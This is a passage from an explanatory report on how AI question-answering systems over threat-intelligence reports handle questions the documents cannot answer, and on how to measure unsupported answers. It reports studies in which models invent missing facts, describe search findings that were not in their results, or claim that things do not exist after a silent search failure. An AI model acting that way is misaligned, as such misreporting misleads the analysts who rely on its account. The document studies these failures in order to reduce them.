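A near-miss question often needs several facts, but the report supplies only some of them. To answer "Who sponsors the group behind the loader at Harrow Freight?", a model must identify the loader, the group that uses it, and the group's sponsor. The report gives the loader (Tindrop) and the group (Slate Heron) but not the sponsor. Lathkar argues that the first fact can make the model's answer less reliable, because it gives the model a starting point for filling in the rest from memory.

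Lathkar had the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer 160 three-step questions from a public test set using retrieved passages. He added zero, one, two or three of the correct intermediate facts to the prompt. Software rated how confident each answer sounded from its hedging phrases and the number of names it contained. Separately, Lathkar had marked the questions on which a more expensive system, which retrieves from a knowledge graph, did better than the plain one, as these were the questions where the plain system's answer needed improving.

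The result is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a randomly chosen question from the marked group got a more confident-sounding answer than a randomly chosen question from the rest. At 0.5, confident wording doesn't help the reader tell the two groups apart. Above 0.5, it is a bad sign, because marked questions tend to get the more confident-sounding answers.

| Correct facts supplied | Score |
|---|---|
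| 0 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.536 |

The experiment does not prove Lathkar's causal claim that one confirmed fact increases confident errors. The score measures how confidence is spread across questions, so it could rise without any more wrong answers. The experiment also kept the marks from the original answers, so a question marked as a problem still counted as one even if the added fact led the model to the right answer. The paper's significance tests compare each score with 0.5, but the claim depends on the rise from 0.613 to 0.656, which is small for 160 questions.

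The pattern also did not hold in every test. The score barely moved on two-step questions, and on four-step questions it fell from 0.672 to 0.649 when Lathkar supplied one fact. A smaller Claude model's score peaked at two facts instead of one, and Llama 3.1 8B's score did not rise. Lathkar predicted that systems that retrieve in several rounds would show the same peak after their first round, but in his test with GPT-4o the score fell slightly, from 0.575 to 0.557.

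The drop at the end of the table is the better-supported finding. Once the model had all three facts, confident wording no longer pointed to a problem, which suggests that missing evidence caused the pattern. For the Slate Heron question, the report supplies two of the three facts, and the score for two facts was slightly lower than for none. The numbers don't show that this question is especially dangerous, but they are a reason for an analyst not to trust an answer more because it begins with correct details about Tindrop.

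### Reasoning past the gap

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often thousands of words, before they give a final answer. *AbstentionBench* suggested that this doesn't help when the report is silent, even though the model has room to check whether the text contains the answer.

The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including SQuAD 2.0 and sets covering medicine, scientific papers and maths problems with necessary information removed. None consists of threat reports. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average, and they did worse even in maths and science, the subjects their training had emphasised. When the researchers let a reasoning model think for longer, its accuracy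 on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Among ordinary Llama models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), size made almost no difference to abstention.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar weakness. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested six newer families of open models on questions from AbstentionBench and a second benchmark. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, and the gap was larger than in the ordinary versions. All of them also abstained less reliably than 83 people who took a small sample of the same questions. This comparison favours the people, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and only had to choose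 between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to point out the problem in their own words, although their prompt warned that information might be missing.

For larger commercial models, the effect of extra reasoning seems to depend on the task. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on instructions for robots, some of which referred to objects that were not in the scene. Higher reasoning levels made the model abstain less often. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked the smaller GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that did not exist. The model correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at the lowest reasoning level and 65.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance. These results do not show that reasoning solves the problem, and the tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

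Models often identify missing information in their written reasoning but answer anyway. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, give the example of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The problem doesn't give the rate for the first sixteen minutes. A typical reasoning model writes within a few sentences that this rate is missing, then assumes one and states an exact price. In their tests, the small model Qwen3-4B still gave an answer more than 40% of the time when it identified a missing premise. Tsvilodub and colleagues likewise found that models had usually identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning.

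A reasoning model could go wrong in the same way on a question about Lindmoor. The Slate Heron report gives dates for Tindrop at Harrow Freight but none for Lindmoor. Asked how long Tindrop ran at Lindmoor, the model might note the missing dates, assume that the two break-ins ran in parallel, and answer "fourteen days".

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for the gap inside the model as well as in its text. They gave five reasoning models maths problems with missing or contradictory information, and explicitly allowed the reply "I don't know". When the models failed, they either invented the missing detail and solved the problem, or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit, often after noting that the problem had no solution. For the weakest model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 27.8% of responses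 were invented answers and 55.3% never finished.

The researchers first interrupted the reasoning at intervals and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where the reasoning had kept repeating itself, the model could correctly answer "I don't know" at one of these points. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were right. This second test is less convincing, because the model can tell from the request that something is wrong with the problem.

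They then used 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. By the end of the reasoning, the probe could distinguish the two kinds of problem with more than 80% accuracy for most of the models, compared with 50% for guessing. The information was therefore present inside these models, but they may not have used it to choose their answers.

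Liu and colleagues tested whether the signal could be useful by running the probe during the reasoning. Whenever the probe indicated an unanswerable problem, the system warned the model that information might be missing, instructed it to stop and reply "I don't know" if so, and cut the reasoning short. The 8-billion-parameter model's abstention rate on unanswerable problems rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. For Qwen3-14B, the strongest of the five models, abstention rose from 54.2% to 78.2%, and accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.0%.

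Most of the benefit came from the inserted warning. When the researchers cut the reasoning short without it, the smaller model abstained only 26.1% of the time, and its invented answers rose from 27.8% to 33.4% of responses. Stopping a model early therefore doesn't help if it still treats answering as its task. Li and Gu got a similar improvement without a probe by adding two sentences that told the model to answer if it could and abstain if it couldn't. Qwen3-4B's abstention rate rose from 47.0% to 74.8%, with almost no loss on answerable questions. A security team can add such an instruction to any assistant, whereas the probe requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell online access to their models generally don't provide.

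## What should the system say and do when the report has no answer?

The retailer's analyst asks which vulnerability Slate Heron exploits, and the assistant replies, "I cannot answer that question." This is better than an invented CVE number, but the analyst still has to decide what to patch. The analyst also can't tell whether the report omits the answer, the search missed it or the software broke. A more useful reply would read like this (the collection is as fictional as the report):

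> The reports do not say whether Slate Heron exploits a vulnerability, or which one. I searched 412 reports, the newest from 30 November 2026, for "Slate Heron" and "Tindrop". Only one matched, and I read all of it. It describes break-ins at two organisations in March 2026 but not how the group got in. The company that wrote it may know more. Your own remote-access, file-transfer and email logs from before Tindrop appeared may show how the group got into your network.

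When the report has no answer, the system's reply should name the missing fact, describe the search, give the closest information in the report and suggest where to look next. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar reply for tax documents. Its system explains in plain language why it is abstaining, and can show the closest passages and explain why they aren't enough. An auditor can later use the message to check that the system didn't make up an answer.

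The reply also has to make sense to a reader who sees only the reply. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 258 replies that failed because readers could not use them. More than 40% pointed to material the reader couldn't see, and more than 40% used labels the agent had made up while working. A reply such as "Passage 3 lacks the access field" would have both faults.

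Software should write the sentence about the search from its own log, because a model can invent the details of a search too. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) hid the passages containing the answers to 557 general-knowledge questions from a Wikipedia search tool. In one version, the tool returned a message saying that nothing reliable had been found. Search-R1, a small model trained to use search, nearly always answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers, its reasoning described a finding that wasn't in its search results.

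Other unanswerable questions call for different replies:

| Question | Bad reply | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Which ransomware did Slate Heron use at Lindmoor? | It used Greyvault. | The authors state that they saw no ransomware in either network. |
| Which state sponsors Slate Heron? | None. It is a criminal group. | The report names no sponsor and does not establish whether the group has one. |
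| On which day did the group break into Lindmoor? | 3 March. | The report gives only the month, March 2026. |
| How long did Tindrop run at Lindmoor? | Fourteen days. | The report gives no dates for Lindmoor. At Harrow Freight, Tindrop ran from 3 to 17 March. |
| Who attacked Harrow Freight? (A second report blames Umber Fox.) | Slate Heron. | One company blames Slate Heron and another blames Umber Fox. These may be two names for one group. |

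The good replies about the date and length of the attack are partial answers. A partial answer should start with what is missing from the report. If the Harrow Freight dates came first, an analyst in a hurry might copy "fourteen days" into a ticket about Lindmoor.

### Four messages that sound alike

An analyst who gets no answer needs to know which of four things happened, because each calls for a different next step.

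| Message | When the system may send it | What the analyst does next |
|---|---|---|
| "The reports do not say" | It has read the relevant reports in full, and none contains the answer | Looks outside the collection |
| "I did not find it" | The search worked, but the system read only some passages | Searches again with other terms |
| "The reports disagree" | Two reports give answers that cannot both be right | Compares the evidence behind each |
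| "The search failed" | Part of the search did not run, or did not run as intended | Repairs the search and repeats it |

A plain RAG system that has seen only three short passages can honestly say only "I did not find it". Before it can say "the reports do not say", it has to read the whole Slate Heron report and look for the group under its other names. The message should also give the date of the newest report. In *CortexCTI*, Cheng, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a threat-intelligence database they built for AI agents and warn that an empty result may only mean that the collection hasn't caught up with a new campaign. When an agent searches the reference records in their system, the reply includes the number of records that match its filter, so an agent that sees a zero can change a search term before it concludes anything.

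Many search services fail without returning an error. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) queried a commercial database for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The search term "vp" returned 28,417 people, but "vice_president", which the database doesn't recognize, returned no people and no error message. When the researchers typed the range of company sizes with a hyphen instead of a comma, the database ignored the range and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no range.

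Li and colleagues then gave twelve language models ordinary tasks that involved such services. When a search failed silently, the models noticed in only 12% of cases. In 41% they told the user that what they had searched for did not exist, and in another 12% they invented a figure. A search of threat reports could fail in the same way if the collection lists Slate Heron as "Umber Fox", or if a date filter requires a different format. The models chose a wrong term in all 88 attempts when the service's description gave only examples of the accepted terms, but in none of 89 attempts when the machine-readable description listed them all.

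*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that in between 6% and 26% of runs with a visible tool fault, such as a locked database or a cut-off result, the agent confidently made up an answer. This happened when the agent accepted the faulty data as soon as it received it. The safest design is therefore for the search software to detect the fault and send "the search failed" itself, so the model never has to interpret an empty result.

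Software can't choose among the other three messages so easily, and models are not good at it. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models answered correctly and altered the question or the accompanying text, in most cases so that no reliable answer remained. Each model had to answer or give one of six reasons for declining, including missing information, contradiction, a false premise and the wrong level of detail. When each question came with a single document, Claude 4 Sonnet gave the right reason for 73.0% of the unanswerable ones, the best result of any leading model. Its score was only 36.1% when there were several documents.

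A model can recognize that a question has no answer and still give the wrong reason. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable single-document questions, but it chose the right reason just 54.1% of the time. It also declined more than 60% of the answerable questions. Models in general overused "missing information", which made up 25% of their replies although it was the right reason for at most about one question in six. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A wrong reason matters for threat reports because an analyst who reads "the reports do not say who attacked Harrow Freight" won't learn that two companies have published conflicting answers.

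### How "not mentioned" becomes "did not happen"

Suppose the analyst asks whether Slate Heron steals data, and the assistant replies, "There is no evidence of data theft." This could mean that the report never mentions theft, that investigators looked for signs of theft and found none, or that the search malfunctioned. The lead investigator assumes somebody looked and cancels the review of the retailer's logs. In the ticket, the reply becomes "no data theft", and a lawyer who reads it decides the company needn't notify its customers, even though nobody has checked whether data left the network.

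A safer reply would be, "The report does not mention data theft. It covers two other organisations, so it cannot show what happened on your network."

A system can also make the opposite mistake. Cheng and colleagues point out that one report may recommend watching for a behaviour while another records an actual case of it, and that a system may count both as sightings. If the Slate Heron report advised readers to watch for large uploads, a system could wrongly list data theft among the group's methods. If the system quotes the sentence, the analyst can see that it's only advice.

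### Inference and outside knowledge

The retailer might ask whether Slate Heron will attack more transport companies. No report can settle that, but the group has attacked such companies since at least 2024, so an experienced analyst would probably offer a tentative opinion.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, has rules for this. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, governs how the agencies' analysts write. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on a US intelligence website, the standards date from 2007, and the director approved them again in June 2023.

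ICD 203 requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. If an assumption fills an important gap, they should state it and explain what would change if it were wrong. They must also distinguish likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for the judgement is. The directive gives each likelihood term a range, so "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

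A reply in this style would be:

> The report states that Slate Heron has attacked transport companies since at least 2024. I judge it likely that the group will attack another one. I have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one report from one company.

The analyst can check the first sentence, disagree with the judgement in the second and see from the third how little evidence supports it. But the format doesn't make the judgement good. "Likely" is informative only if about 55–80% of the events the system calls likely do happen, and a model may use the word without meeting that standard.

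ICD 203 also supports the case for labelled additions, since it tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". An assistant that only repeats the report would fail that standard.

Outside knowledge from the model's training is harder to justify than inference, because the analyst has no sentence to check. In Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory when the search tool reported that it had found nothing. On average, they were right on 39% of the questions and wrong on about 43%, a figure that includes hedged answers. The questions were about subjects covered by Wikipedia, so answers from memory would probably be less accurate for a new group such as Slate Heron.

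The same experiment shows that a strict rule can reduce the number of correct answers. On one set of questions, the researchers told Opus 5.5 to reply "unknown" unless it had supporting evidence. Its correct answers from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2% of the questions, while its wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. The rule therefore removed mostly correct answers, though some of these may have become hedged answers, which count as wrong. Sonnet 5.5 lost more wrong answers than correct ones under the same rule.

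One argument for report-only answers is that labels are easily lost. The analyst who copied a CVE number into a ticket without mentioning the assistant would probably also have left out "from general knowledge, not from the reports". But if the assistant refuses to name even APT28's publicly known sponsor, analysts may turn to a public chatbot, which may not label its answers.

The system's response should depend on what the team will do with it. Server addresses, file hashes and CVE numbers should come only from the reports, because people and programs act on them directly. Inference is acceptable if the response shows the sentences it is based on. Outside knowledge can be useful as a lead if the system puts it in a separate part of the response and suggests where to confirm it. For example, the system could say, "Slate Heron may be a new name for an older group; check the vendor's list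 of aliases."

ICD 203 also directs agencies to identify critical gaps in their information and work with the people who collect it. Security teams could borrow this rule by having the assistant keep a list of the questions that the reports leave open. If six analysts ask in one month how Slate Heron gets in, the team has good reason to ask the company that wrote the report. The list should include only questions that received the answer "the reports do not say." If it also includes failed searches, the team may pay for information it already has.

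### When another program reads the reply

In an automated workflow, the reply may go to a program instead of an analyst. Suppose a patching program asks the assistant for Slate Heron's CVE number and gets back an empty field. It may conclude that there is nothing to patch. A structured abstention avoids this by putting the reason and the next step in fixed fields:

```
{
  "status": "not_in_reports",
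  "answer": null,
  "missing": "how Slate Heron gained access",
  "searched": {"reports": 412, "newest": "2026-11-30", "errors": 0},
  "nearest_evidence": "Break-ins at two organisations, March 2026",
  "next_step": "search_own_access_logs"
}
```

Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, tested a similar idea in an assistant that answers merchants' questions at the e-commerce company Shopify. A large coordinating model passes each request to a smaller specialised model. The researchers trained two of the smaller models to return either a result or a short message with a category and a reason. The four categories are an ambiguous request, missing input, a function the model lacks, and a request that belongs with another model.

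One merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50 years old, but the system has no filters for age or gender. Before training, the small model searched for customer tags with those words, and the assistant told the merchant that it found no such customers. After training, the model replied that the filters were unavailable, and the coordinator passed this on and suggested criteria that the system does support. The first reply suggested that the shop had no such customers, when the system had no way to filter for them. Similarly, a failed search of a threat report can lead a system to answer that there was no data theft.

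To collect training examples, the researchers had four judge models label real requests and relabelled a request as one to decline only if all four agreed on the category. On 4,000 test requests, training raised the share of correct responses from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the categories in the prompt without training achieved only 70.5%. Nearly all the gain came from the model that selects groups of customers, which should have declined about 24% of its requests. The other model rarely needed to decline and didn't improve. In a separate comparison on 2,000 real requests, human experts rated 84% of the new system's responses as successful, against 71.5% for the old one. When the small models declined a request, they were right 93% of the time, but they caught only 70% of the requests they should have declined.

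The experiment doesn't show how much the explanation helped, because the researchers didn't compare it with a bare "cannot answer". Other work suggests that the next step is the most valuable field. Panthi and Abdelfattah (*Outcome Monitors*, 2026) gave agents a note whenever a tool returned a bad result. The note named the problem and listed other tools to try, and the share of tasks the agents completed rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. The gain disappeared when the researchers removed the list of tools, but changing the amount of detail about the problem made no detectable difference.

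Chandradevan and colleagues likewise varied the message from their search tool. The figures below are averages for Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, the three that changed their behaviour in response to the message:

| What the search tool returned | Share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained |
|---|---|
| Ordinary passages, no warning | 24.4% |
| Ordinary passages after a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
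| A bare code meaning "no result" | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% |
| The same, plus advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

The warning had little effect, which is a reason to keep labelled guesses out of automated replies. If a model mostly ignores a caution in front of irrelevant passages, it may also ignore "unconfirmed" in front of a server address. These results come from a tool that had exact information about which questions had no answer, which a real search tool lacks. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly kept answering regardless of what the tool returned.

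EARS's fourth category would be useful to a security team. Outside companies' reports are unlikely to contain the answer to "Did Slate Heron steal data from us?", but a program that searches the retailer's own logs might find it. If the system's message includes the name of the right program, the coordinator can forward the question instead of closing it.

Sometimes the person asking has the missing information. If an analyst asks how long the malware was in the network, the assistant needs to know which malware and which network. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) handles such cases by training a small model to choose between answering, asking a question and abstaining. A model then writes the reply from a second prompt. For abstentions, this prompt distinguishes near-miss questions from questions about subjects the documents never mention.

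The trained model chose to abstain on 58.1% of the questions where it should have. Baidya compares this with 13.3% for the most elaborate of three untrained systems, but that figure comes from a different set of questions, on which plain RAG scored 26%. The test was also made easier by a list of missing facts in each prompt. Baidya left this list empty for every answerable question, so the model could do well partly by checking whether it was empty. Even so, the model chose correctly only 25.6% of the time in conversations, compared with 78.4% for single questions. Baidya attributes this to a length limit that cut off the earlier turns.

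All 5,218 of the model's outputs had the correct format, so a correct format doesn't show that a decision was sound. When Baidya asked for Iceland's GDP, the database held only the country's location and a nickname. The model recognised Iceland, chose to answer, and invented a figure in response to the second prompt that would have passed a check of the format alone.

The receiving program also has to wait for the reply before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, does not count an agent as abstaining if it takes a consequential action and adds a warning afterwards. If a firewall program blocks an address and then records that no report supports the block, the retailer's card payments will already have stopped.

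## How is the rate of unsupported answers measured?

A test for unsupported answers needs questions that the reports don't answer, and the result can depend heavily on how testers obtain those questions. Testers may pair a question with the wrong text, write questions that the text almost answers, collect questions from people who haven't seen the report, or derive questions from a database.

### Where the unanswerable questions come from

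The easiest method is to take an ordinary question and give the system passages about something else. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) gave three models five irrelevant documents with each question to imitate a failed search. If a question about Slate Heron arrives with five passages about card fraud, nothing in them looks like an answer, so abstaining is easy. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a public competition for question-answering systems, reports that all 97 unanswerable questions in one of the competition's tests came with no passages at all. A program could therefore get a perfect score on those questions by replying "I don't know" whenever the passages were missing, but a real system's search nearly always returns something.

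Near misses written by people are harder for a system than unanswerable questions made by software. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested the same type of system on three kinds of unanswerable question. It scored 89.6 out of 100 when software made the questions by swapping names, numbers or words in ordinary ones, 83.0 when software paired questions with other paragraphs, and 67.6 when people wrote near misses.

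Near misses also vary. In a sample of 100 from that test, 21 swapped a name, number or date, 20 used a word with the opposite meaning, and 24 asked for something the paragraph didn't give. The question about Slate Heron's vulnerability belongs with those 24, so a test made mostly of swapped names would be a poor measure of how a system handles it. People who write near misses with the text in front of them also tend to use the same few tricks, which models can learn. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi report that a model could sort SQuAD 2.0's questions into answerable and unanswerable with 94% accuracy. The best models they tried reached 79% to 83% on two sets of questions from people who wanted to know the answer, although those questions also came with much longer documents.

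Questions from people who haven't seen the document are closer to the ones an analyst asks. The retailer's analyst asks who sponsors Slate Heron because the team needs to know, whether or not the report contains the answer. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) describes a similar gap between what readers ask and what privacy policies cover. Legal experts looked at relevant, clearly worded questions that a company's privacy policy didn't answer, and judged that a reader could reasonably expect an answer to 95.7% of them.

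The drawback of real questions is that many are badly worded. Of 450 unanswerable Google searches that Asai and Choi examined, 38% were too vague or malformed to have a single answer. A system can often spot such questions without reading any source text. A model that Asai and Choi trained to predict answerability from the question alone was right 73% of the time, compared with 59% for always choosing the more common label. A system could therefore look careful by declining badly worded questions. Xie and colleagues reduced this problem by matching their answerable and unanswerable questions.

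With a database, testers can generate many questions and use software to check that the answers are missing. For *SCARE* (2025), which tests systems that query hospital records, a model wrote questions about plausible but nonexistent database columns, and three annotators had to approve each question. Hamzić and colleagues similarly derived most of their questions about threat reports from a knowledge graph.

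A question can be wrongly treated as unanswerable when a fact is missing from the database but present in the report. Suppose the extraction software records that Slate Heron uses Tindrop but drops the date on which staff removed it. "When did staff remove Tindrop?" then looks unanswerable, and a system that correctly replies "17 March" appears to have given a false answer. The questions also follow the database's structure, so if the database has no place for data theft, the test may include no questions about it.

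### When the label is wrong

Every measured rate of unsupported answers depends on the test questions being labelled correctly. In a sample that Rajpurkar and colleagues checked, 7% of the questions labelled "unanswerable" had answers. On a test with that share of wrong labels, a flawless system would appear to have a false-answer rate of about 7%, while a system that declined every question would appear to have a rate of zero.

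Annotators miss answers more often when they have to skim long documents. In Asai and Choi's sample of Google searches, 8% of the questions labelled unanswerable had an answer in the document supplied. A question-answering model disagreed with the label on nearly half of these, in some cases because it had found the correct answer. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* describes the opposite mistake, in which questions are labelled "yes" or "no" without support. Such labels make the test penalise a system for correctly abstaining.

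To label a question unanswerable from a collection of reports, a tester must establish that none of them contains the answer. *CoverSynth* (2026) reports that, for tests built on company documents, this takes deliberate exploration of the collection. As a shortcut, many testers mark one or more documents as the source of each answer and assume that a system had nothing to answer from if its search returns none of them.

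Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, checked this shortcut on 858 questions from multi-turn conversations. They ran four search methods of increasing quality, kept the top five documents from each, and had language models judge whether those documents supported the reference answer. Excluding cases where the documents supported part of the answer, the shortcut was right in about 68% of the cases it called insufficient with the weakest search, but only about 10% with the strongest. A better search finds more documents that contain the answer but that nobody marked. For a question about why glucose meters don't react to other sugars, the search returned an unmarked page explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only to glucose. The marked document contained the same passage word for word, yet the shortcut would count a correct answer based on the retrieved page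 as false.

The judges might have been too generous, so Kochergin and Konovalov also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, label 250 cases without knowing which search had produced them. By its labels, the shortcut's accuracy fell from 70% to 21%. A small model, Qwen3-4B, correctly answered 62% to 67% of the disputed questions with the retrieved documents and 1% with no documents. On a second dataset, where people had marked the sources, accuracy fell from 72% to 50%. The judges agreed only moderately on individual cases, so the decline is more certain than any single percentage.

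The choice of label can also change which system looks best. When Kochergin and Konovalov replaced the shortcut with labels based on content, 75 of 258 comparisons that a study of this kind might report changed direction or statistical significance. Threat reports probably have the same problem, since several companies may describe the same attack. If a tester marks only the Slate Heron report as the source and the search returns a second company's account of the Harrow Freight break-in, the tester has to read that account before deciding whether the system should have abstained.

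### Two systems with almost the same score

Suppose a tester asks two systems the same 100 questions, of which 80 are answerable. Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, propose sorting responses by whether the question had an answer and what the system did. The sorted responses might look like this:

| Question and response | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
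| Answerable, correct answer | 70 | 64 |
| Answerable, wrong answer | 6 | 2 |
| Answerable, abstained | 4 | 14 |
| Unanswerable, gave an answer | 10 | 3 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 10 | 17 |

The usual overall score adds the correct answers to the correct abstentions, which gives 80 for A and 81 for B. Four other measures separate the systems much more clearly:

| Measure | Calculation | System A | System B |
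|---|---|---|---|
| False-answer rate | Unanswerable questions answered ÷ all unanswerable questions | 50% | 15% |
| Over-abstention rate | Answerable questions declined ÷ all answerable questions | 5% | 17.5% |
| Coverage | All questions answered ÷ all questions | 86% | 69% |
| Unsupported share of delivered answers | Unanswerable questions answered ÷ all questions answered | 11.6% | 4.3% |

The false-answer rate measures how often a system answers unanswerable questions. An analyst sees only the answers the system gives, and so may care more about the share of those answers that lack support. System A gives 86 answers, 10 of them (12%) to unanswerable questions, and System B gives 69, 3 of them (4%) to unanswerable questions. These shares are minimums, because some of the wrong answers to answerable questions may also lack support in the reports.

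The last measure also depends on what people ask. Suppose 60 of the 100 questions are unanswerable and each system keeps the same two error rates. A then answers 38 answerable questions and 30 unanswerable ones, so 44% of its answers are unsupported. B answers 33 and 9, which makes 21%. In general, if u is the share of questions that are unanswerable, F the false-answer rate and O the over-abstention rate, the unsupported share is

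uF / (uF + (1 − u)(1 − O)).

A team can estimate u, the share of questions its reports cannot answer, by checking a sample of its analysts' past questions against the reports. If it relies instead on a test with few unanswerable questions, it will underestimate the rate of unsupported answers, especially for questions about details such as CVE numbers, which most threat reports omit.

A low false-answer rate means little without the over-abstention rate. In *VisionTrap*, Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025) asked models unanswerable questions about pictures, such as what a mechanical horse eats, and ordinary questions about normal pictures. The small model LLaVA declined 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, more than any other model, but it also declined 97.2% of the answerable ones.

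### Scores that combine answers and abstentions

Wen and colleagues list more than a dozen measures of abstention. One of them, reliable accuracy, is the share of a system's answers that are correct. It is 70 out of 86 for A, or 81%, and 64 out of 69 for B, or 93%. Reliable accuracy doesn't account for how often a system abstains, so a system that correctly answers one easy question and declines the other 99 scores 100%.

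Effective reliability is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong or false ones, divided by the number of questions. An abstention adds and subtracts nothing. A scores (70 − 16) / 100, or 0.54, and B scores (64 − 5) / 100, or 0.59.

The two systems score close together on effective reliability because it penalizes a wrong answer by only as much as it rewards a correct one. If the penalty is three points, A scores 22 and B scores 49. If it is half a point, A is slightly ahead, with 62 to B's 61.5. The two systems tie at a penalty of about 0.55 points. A team whose analysts check every answer against the report might set the penalty below that and choose A. If answers go straight to a firewall, a wrong one does far more harm, so B is the better choice.

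Measures with the same name may use different formulas. Kirichenko and colleagues use "abstention recall" for the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, which is 100% minus the false-answer rate. A's recall is 50% by this formula. Wen and colleagues' formula also counts each wrong answer to an answerable question as a case where the system should have abstained, which lowers A's recall to 10 out of 26, or 38%. Abstention precision, the share of abstentions that were right, is higher for A (71%) than for B (55%) because B declined more answerable questions.

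If a system attaches a confidence score to each answer, a tester can draw an accuracy-rejection curve by withdrawing the least confident answers first and plotting the accuracy of those that remain. Suppose A's 17 least confident answers are 6 correct answers, 4 wrong ones and 7 false ones. Withdrawing them raises A's accuracy from 81% to 93% and makes its results identical to B's in every row of the first table. A and B could therefore be the same model with different thresholds for answering. Testing each system once can't rule this out, but comparing their curves can. If one curve is higher, that system's remaining answers are more accurate at the same rate of rejection. If the scores contain no information about which answers are wrong, the curve is roughly flat.

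Some researchers plot accuracy, or equivalently the error rate, against coverage. They may also summarize the curve by the area under it, but that area averages over every threshold, including many that no security team would choose. A more practical measure is the highest coverage the system can reach while keeping accuracy above a fixed level, such as 95%.

The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it can look excellent even when the scores are poorly calibrated, for example when answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right only 60% of the time. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026) score an answer by rerunning the system with changes, such as rewording a search or telling the model that the documents found so far are unhelpful. The score is the share of reruns that reach the original answer. Using it to decide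 when to abstain improved two combined measures of abstention by about 5% over earlier methods.

### Thirteen models and 614 questions about radiology reports

The closest real parallel to systems A and B comes from medicine. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) tested 13 language models on 614 questions about 104 reports on medical scans. Physicians wrote the questions without seeing the reports, working from referrals that explained why each patient needed a scan. As a result, about a quarter of the questions (154) had no answer in the report. Each model had to copy the shortest passage that answered the question or mark the question as unanswerable.

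Researchers usually score this test with a single number, F1. A correct abstention earns 1, and a wrong decision about whether to answer earns 0. Otherwise the score, between 0 and 1, measures how many words the model's passage shares with the reference answer. With no examples in the prompt, 11 of the 13 models had an average F1 between 0.669 and 0.738. Their false-answer rates ranged from 11.7% to 26.0%. Six of the 13 models illustrate the spread:

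| Model | F1 | False-answer rate | Over-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.748 | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.717 | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.714 | 16.2% | 5.7% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.710 | 22.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.676 | 26.0% | 13.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.588 | 18.2% | 20.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaMA 4 Maverick have almost the same F1, but Maverick gave 35 false answers and Sonnet gave 18. Maverick also declined fewer answerable questions, so part of the difference is that it tended to answer more often. That tendency can't explain DeepSeek V3.2's false answers, because DeepSeek declined about as many answerable questions as Sonnet and still gave more than twice as many false answers.

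It is unclear whether models that are better at finding the right passage also give fewer false answers. Across the 13 models, a higher F1 went with a lower false-answer rate (a correlation of −0.59), but F1 includes credit for correct abstentions. When Sinha and McDonald scored only the answerable questions, the correlation shrank to −0.28, which could be chance. They also made the comparison within each model, using the 52 reports that had both answerable and unanswerable questions. A model that extracted better answers from a report was no less likely to give a false answer about the same report. With only about four answerable questions per report, this comparison could have missed a modest effect.

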